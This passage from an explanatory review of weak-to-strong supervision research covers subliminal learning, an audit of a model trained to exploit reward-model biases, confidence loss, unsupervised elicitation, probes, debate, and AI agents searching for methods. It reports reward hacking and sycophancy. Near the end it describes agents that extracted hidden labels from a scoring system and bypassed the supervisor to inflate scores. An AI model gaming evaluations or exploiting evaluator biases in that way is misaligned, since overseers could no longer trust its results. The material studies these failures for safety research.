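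A simplified calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and that giving the teacher its trait changes its parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

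ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, whatever the input is, even a list of numbers. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's parameters or at right angles to them, but never away. The argument fails when the two models start from different parameters, because the same change in output may then correspond to a completely different change inside each model. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but it covers only a small training step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after full fine-tuning.

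Subliminal learning and the copying of visible errors have different remedies. If an expert corrected the code reviewer's labels, a student could no longer learn the reviewer's mistakes from them. But a list of numbers contains no mistakes to correct, so filtering the data for errors may not prevent subliminal learning, while changing the student's base model usually would.

People share no parameters with the models they train, so this risk arises only when developers use AI supervisors. It is most relevant when one version of a model produces training data for another built on the same base. Models of different sizes don't share their starting parameters, so in a chain of them, ordinary shared mistakes are the greater concern.

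### From known biases to new ones

Researchers publish many papers on what AI judges overrate, and later models may be trained on them. Anthropic tested what a model might do with such knowledge. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. These included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and a tendency to mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

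The researchers first continued a model's pretraining on synthetic documents, such as research abstracts and company memos, that described the 52 biases as fact. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of them. The simulated reward model had those 47 biases but was indifferent to the other five, and the researchers removed example answers to requests where any of the five could apply.

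After training on documents about the biases, the model still exploited them about as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Once training also rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them, it exploited the other five substantially more often too.

The model also picked up new biases from its prompt. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favored code blocks, then asked about a different article on solar panels. The model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block. It adopted such habits more often when an article attributed the preference to reward models than when the article attributed it to something else.

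The model had therefore learned something more general than 47 separate habits. Its behaviour fits the rule "do whatever reward models rate highly", which is close to what a human simulator does, with a reward model in place of the person. If a student has learned that rule, it may turn to other biases it has read about when developers correct one.

Marks and colleagues set out to produce this behaviour. They stated the biases plainly in the training documents and rewarded the model for exploiting dozens of them. The experiment shows that a model can generalise this way, but not how often ordinary training leads to it.

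### Can AI judge open-ended work?

Much of the case for AI supervision depends on models judging work that nobody can check mechanically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

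The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

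The human figure also applies only to clear cases. Before discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, little better than chance, so Baig and colleagues had to look for proposals that experts could agree on.

Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs prompted by the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Averaging over both orders can cancel a preference for whichever proposal comes first, but not one for proposals that follow the question closely.

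A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote very little and could not search the web. The results partly support this objection, because Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. The other models did not improve as consistently with more effort.

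The labels are also opinions, since nobody has carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeed. A model could score well by learning to predict what these researchers like, and one with better judgment would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. The test would suit developers who want a substitute for expert feedback, but they can't use it to determine whether a model has surpassed the experts' judgment or learned to imitate it.

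Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with the human researchers. In the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 already chose the preferred proposal 69% of the time.

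## What reduces the copying of errors, and how well does it work?

In experiments, several training methods make students copy far fewer of their supervisors' errors, but none has worked on every task researchers tried. Each method adds information that the supervisor's labels lack, such as the student's own predictions, questions that people can judge reliably, or arguments from another model. How well a method works depends on whether that information is right where the supervisor is wrong.

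### Reinforcing the student's own answers

Plain training compares the student's prediction only with the supervisor's label. Burns and colleagues added a second comparison, between the student's prediction and a rounded version of itself. They call the result a confidence loss:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor) + α × CE(student, rounded student)

CE is cross-entropy, and the rounded prediction is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α grew from zero to its full value of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

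This is equivalent to training on a single blended label, made from the supervisor's label and the student's rounded prediction. Suppose a small supervising model gives a program a 70% chance of being correct, while the student gives it 20%, which rounds to zero. The blended label is then (1 − α) × 70%:

| α | Blended label for "correct" | Effect on the student's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 70% | moves it a long way towards the supervisor |
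| 0.5 | 35% | moves it slightly towards the supervisor |
| 0.75 | 17.5% | moves it slightly away from the supervisor |

With α at 0.75, the blended label for an answer the student rounds down cannot exceed 25%, however confident the supervisor is. The supervisor therefore has the most influence early in training, while α is small. In this example, the blended label drops below 50% about 8% of the way through training. After that, training mostly strengthens the answer the student already favours.

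Suppose the student judges a program faulty and its supervisor says it works. The confidence loss helps preserve the student's answer, which plain training would have weakened, whether that answer is correct or mistaken. On a two-choice question, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, so the confidence loss helps only if the student is usually the one that is right.

On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, and on many datasets the student closed almost the whole gap. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. They also overfitted less. When the gap between the models was large, using the correct answers instead of the weak labels to choose when to stop training raised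 PGR by about 15 percentage points with plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it, presumably because their own leanings were less reliable. The loss also had little effect or did some harm on datasets where larger models performed worse than smaller ones even when they learned from correct labels. It barely helped when every prompt contained the supervisor's answer, perhaps because the students' confident answers were already copies of the supervisor's.

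The method also requires a rough idea of how many answers should be "yes". Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch of examples rounded up, which suited their balanced datasets. This threshold usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings. It is practical only for questions with few possible answers, so the method doesn't carry over directly to students that write out solutions.

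For reward modelling, the most successful change was to add a training step before the student saw any weak labels. Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate responses, without using the raters' preferences. They intended this to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model, and it raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. But people or stronger models may have written some of those responses, so the student may also have learned directly from good examples.

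Burns and colleagues ran preliminary tests of more general remedies. They found no significant improvement from stronger penalties on large weights, smaller updates to the model or a loss designed for noisy labels. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate.

### Training only on questions the supervisor can judge

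Supervisors often make most of their mistakes on hard questions. Developers could therefore train the student only on easy questions, where the labels are reliable, and hope that it applies the same skill to hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. Training only on easy questions removes many of the wrong labels, but the student then has to answer questions unlike any in its training.

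Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles rated for difficulty by how people perform on them. They trained models on the correct moves for easy puzzles, using rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300, and tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

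On the language tasks, the researchers measured a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could consistently answer it. Even when every label was correct and the number of training examples was fixed, students trained only on easy questions were generally less accurate than those also trained on harder ones. Large models still often did well after training on easy questions.

The supervisor also has to know which questions she can judge. The code reviewer from the earlier examples, who never tests large numbers, would probably think a tidy program with the rounding fault was easy to judge. If the developers kept only the verdicts she was sure of, they would keep many of her mistakes. Even if they removed every mistake, the student could still learn to predict her approval, just as the reporter in the diamond vault example could learn from perfect data to simulate people.

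### Finding labels without a supervisor

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ignore the supervisor's labels altogether. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. It gives each set a score:

score = w × Σ log P(label | question, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

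The model calculates each probability with the other labelled examples in its prompt, and w is a constant. Labels that follow a concept the model recognises, such as whether a solution is correct, score higher than arbitrary labels because they are easier to predict from one another.

The search starts with eight examples labelled at random. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so it can recover from a bad start. After the search, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

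The contradiction rule can be simple, for example that two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be right. Without such a rule, the search can settle on giving every example the same label, because identical labels are easy to predict. This almost always happened when the task was comparing two chat responses.

On three tasks, models trained on ICM's labels were almost as accurate as models trained on correct ones:

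| | Correct labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Guessing an author's gender from blog posts | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The misconceptions result is encouraging because the popular answers on this test are wrong. The blog task comes closest to a test of superhuman ability, since people were right only 60% of the time. The model did not reach its full accuracy on this task when prompted with human labels.

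On a fourth task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chat responses, ICM reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training on one person's label per example. The answers counted as correct were majority votes among four people, so the test cannot show whether the model had surpassed human judgment or had only learned to predict it better.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They built one reward model from ICM's labels on 5,000 pairs of responses and another from high-quality human labels, then trained an assistant with each. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so a mistake that all three reward models shared would not have shown up.

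ICM fails when the model has no reason to think of the concept that developers want. When researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun but asked the model only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. Developers can state that preference, but a subtler standard may be hard to put into words, and the model could then find coherent labels that follow a different standard.

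*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, connects this kind of search to description length. It treats the pretrained model as a code for describing behaviour, so the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description. Whether those labels are also true depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If much of its training text repeats a human misconception, labels that follow the misconception could also be very coherent.

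### When the most prominent answer is not the true one

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show this problem in an older label-free method. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and three co-authors introduced in 2022, uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers show the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋, and training minimises

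(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out hedging, such as giving each a probability of 50%. Burns and his co-authors had argued that few features of a model other than its knowledge would meet these conditions.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet them perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms are zero. For the code reviewer's programs, "would she approve it?" is therefore as good a solution as "is it correct?" Which property a real probe finds depends on which is most prominent in the model's activations, and the proof doesn't cover that.

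In one experiment, the researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive. To each review they added a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. CCS and two other label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but mostly failed to predict whether the review was positive. A probe trained on correct labels still predicted this well, so the model's activations contained the right answer.

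In another test, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The prompt showed her classifying texts correctly except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other two methods usually gave the correct answer.

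Farquhar and colleagues point out that the film-review probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, not what she believed. The wider worry is that a capable model needs to represent many people's beliefs to predict what they write. Those beliefs are mostly consistent too, so a better consistency test might still not separate them from the model's own knowledge.

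ICM's demand that labels predict one another was partly an answer to this criticism. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found similar failures in a wider range of methods, including a cheaper relative of ICM. They gave a Llama model pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random:

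| Feature added to one solution | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with it | more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | less than 5 points |
| A different verb tense | less than 2 points |

Agreement was the most harmful distraction, which is worrying because human opinions are what overseers would most want these methods to ignore. The pattern was similar for public statements with both a political leaning and a fact-check rating. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

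The researchers also tested two other conditions that overseers are likely to face, the first being a shortage of examples of bad behavior. They trained detectors of malicious computer commands on data that was 99% or 100% safe, and scored them by how often they ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing would score 0.5. The only method to score above 0.75 was a probe trained on separate, easy questions about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

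The other condition is that some questions have no answer the model could know. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political value judgments, the methods were about as confident on the value judgments as on the maths. Averaging many probes or combining label-free training with easy labelled questions helped only sometimes.

Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes but did no fine-tuning, so their results don't show how the full versions of ICM or the confidence loss would perform. Their most important warning is that these failures can go undetected. The methods are most useful where nobody has the correct answers, so nobody would notice that a probe had found the wrong property.

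### Reading the answer from inside the model

A probe trained on some correct answers is less likely to learn the wrong property. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether such probes could find the right answer in models that had learned to give a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 tasks. Each resulting model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error if it contains the name Bob. For example, when the task is addition and the prompt contains "Bob", the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

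The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's context, then used them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This resembles a situation where overseers can check a model only on easy questions but need to know the truth about hard ones that it answers wrongly. They measured how often a probe ranked a true item above a false one:

| Probe | Ranking score on hard questions |
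|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's answers, tested in Bob's context | 0.53 |
| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions, tested in Bob's context | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct answers, tested in Alice's context | 0.87 |

The best probe closed 75% of the gap between the other two, and 89% when the researchers changed only the context and not the difficulty. So a model trained to give wrong answers still retained much of what it had learned about the right ones, and a probe could read it.

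Probes on the network's middle layers usually followed the truth in both contexts, while those on later layers sometimes reproduced the model's wrong output. A badly placed probe can therefore also copy the supervisor's errors. The researchers chose the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well on its training context as it did at the best layer. This method doesn't require any answers from Bob's context.

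Label-free probes did worse. CCS closed 54% of the gap when it was fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it was fitted to all the questions, as its designers intended. A similar method fell from 54% to 36%. The probes could use the hard questions because they don't need labels, but the extra data made them worse.

Overseers could also use activations to detect untrustworthy output without recovering the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the results from probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions that produced an unusual pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of about 0.95, although the researchers had given them no examples of wrong output.

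These models make the problem easier because half of their fine-tuning rewarded correct answers, so training favored models that kept working out the truth, and because a single name in the prompt triggered the errors. A student that learns only from a mistaken supervisor has no context like Alice's, where correct answers were rewarded. Probes may work less well on models whose errors weren't planted deliberately, as happened with the detector tested on faulty programs after RLHF.

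### Describing the evaluator to the model

A model might copy fewer of its evaluator's errors if each training prompt described the kind of evaluator that would judge the answer. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add such a description to every training prompt. When they later use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any it was trained with. They hope the model will associate the errors with the flawed evaluators and not repeat them when the prompt describes a better one.

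In one of their experiments, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model says whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| Model says "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

During training, the described suggestibility, s, varied between 0.5 and 1.5. When the user is wrong, agreeing earns more than correcting them if s is above 1. If the values are spread evenly, agreeing earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting, so a model that isn't told s has no incentive to correct anyone. A model that is told s can earn more by correcting users when s is below 1 and agreeing when it is above 1. For the test, the researchers set s to zero, a value that never appeared in training.

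| | Agrees with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with mismatched descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The mismatched descriptions show that the text added to the prompt had to be accurate. But the method was unreliable, because three of the nine training runs with correct descriptions failed to overcome the model's original sycophancy, even on simple sums.

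In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on political texts with a progressive or conservative slant, described the slant in each training prompt, and then asked the model for unbiased answers. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without descriptions. The original model scored 82.0% before fine-tuning, though it refused more requests. The descriptions therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handedness caused by the slanted data.

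Both experiments gave the model contrasting evaluators. Some of the addition rewards favoured honesty, and the political slants ran in opposite directions, with the desired behaviour somewhere between them. The code reviewer provides no contrast because she skips large numbers every time. Her employers could describe her to the model as "a reviewer who tests only small numbers" and later ask it for the verdict of one who tests everything, but only if they had already noticed her habit. Another risk is that a model told to satisfy an ideal evaluator might predict what people imagine such an evaluator would say.

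### Giving the supervisor better arguments

Debate and AI critique are meant to correct the labels before the student learns from them. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a debate method with a weak model as supervisor. Two other models argue for and against a proposed answer to a science question. After several rounds, the weak model reads both sides' final explanations and decides whether the answer is right. The strong student then trains on these decisions.

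Critics are a promising remedy for the code reviewer's errors because they could show her an input that makes a program fail. Suppose they persuade her to reject 80 of the 100 programs with the rounding fault, raising the accuracy of her labels from 90% to 98%. More importantly, most of her labels on this kind of program are now right, so a student can learn the correct rule from them, as long as the 20 remaining mistakes don't form a pattern of their own.

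*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested how much a weak judge gains from longer debates when its verdicts provide the reward for training. The researchers weakened an AI judge by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. They compared one debater alone, a debater with an opponent, and a debater with an opponent plus a rebuttal. The judge's verdicts stayed closest to the correct answers with the rebuttal and drifted furthest with one debater alone. The trained models were likewise most accurate with the rebuttal and least accurate with one debater alone.

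Preliminary experiments found no benefit from the rebuttal when the judge was of normal strength. Debate only partly made up for the weakened judge's weakness. When both judges heard a debater and an opponent, the weakened judge was still much less reliable than the normal one.

Critique has also done poorly on a harder test. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues hand-tuned methods including critique and label-free elicitation on chat preferences, and none exceeded a PGR of 0.23. In the critique method, the strong student learned by reinforcement learning to write critiques that would help the weak supervisor judge better.

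Better arguments help only if the judge can tell that they are better. The crowd-workers who preferred a persuasive defence of a misconception had also seen a reasoned correction. With judges like these, debate could produce the same wrong labels, with stronger arguments for them.

### Letting AI agents search for a method

Wen and colleagues then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared their code and results. After five days and about $18,000 of computing and model use, they found the method that reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat data.

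Several of the agents' methods combine the remedies above. One, with a PGR of 0.93, uses CCS and the weak labels to find a likely truth direction in the student's activations. It gives more weight to the weak labels that agree with this direction, then adjusts the student so that its preference stays the same when the two responses swap places.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong. Suppose the student gives a response an 80% chance of being the worse of two, but the supervisor prefers it. On comparisons like this one, the method estimates that the supervisor prefers the better response 90% of the time when the student is wrong, and still prefers the worse response 40% of the time when the student is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the response is worse becomes

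(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 64%

The label lowers the student's confidence without reversing its answer. The student trains on the revised probabilities, and the method then uses the student's new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's errors. This method is more flexible than the confidence loss, which gives every label the same weight at a given point in training, but it still depends on the student's initial predictions being informative.

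The methods did not always transfer to new tasks. The agents had developed two of them on chat data, and Wen and colleagues applied these to mathematics and code, adjusting only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's predictions before training were much weaker.

The researchers also tried the method that estimates the supervisor's errors on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. The model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they could have drawn out stronger preferences, for example by letting the model reason before it chose, but did not test this.

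The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring system as often as they liked and learn the PGR each time, which real overseers would not be able to do. The agents could therefore keep whatever happened to score well. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the supervisor's accuracy is 20 points below the ceiling, and 100 equally good methods are each right about 80% of the time. If chance affects each method's score independently, the best of the 100 will appear about 3 points more accurate than it is, which adds about 0.16 to its PGR. That is too little to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but enough to make a mediocre method look useful.

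Some agents went further and extracted the hidden labels. On a test like this one, changing a single answer raises or lowers PGR by 0.005, so an agent can tell which answer is correct from the direction of the change. The agents did this for the five answers they were least sure of. They also trained repeatedly from whichever random starting point had scored best and, on the coding task, ran the programs to see whether they worked, bypassing the supervisor and the student. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. Limiting submissions stopped it only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

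Even without such tricks, the search depended on the correct answers, because they determined which methods the agents kept, though they never appeared in the students' training data. On a task that people can't judge, developers would have to search for methods on other tasks with known answers and hope that the best ones transfer. The evidence from code and Claude Sonnet 4 about such transfer is discouraging.

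The supervisor's own labels could not replace the hidden answers either, because the search would then favour methods whose students copy the supervisor's errors.
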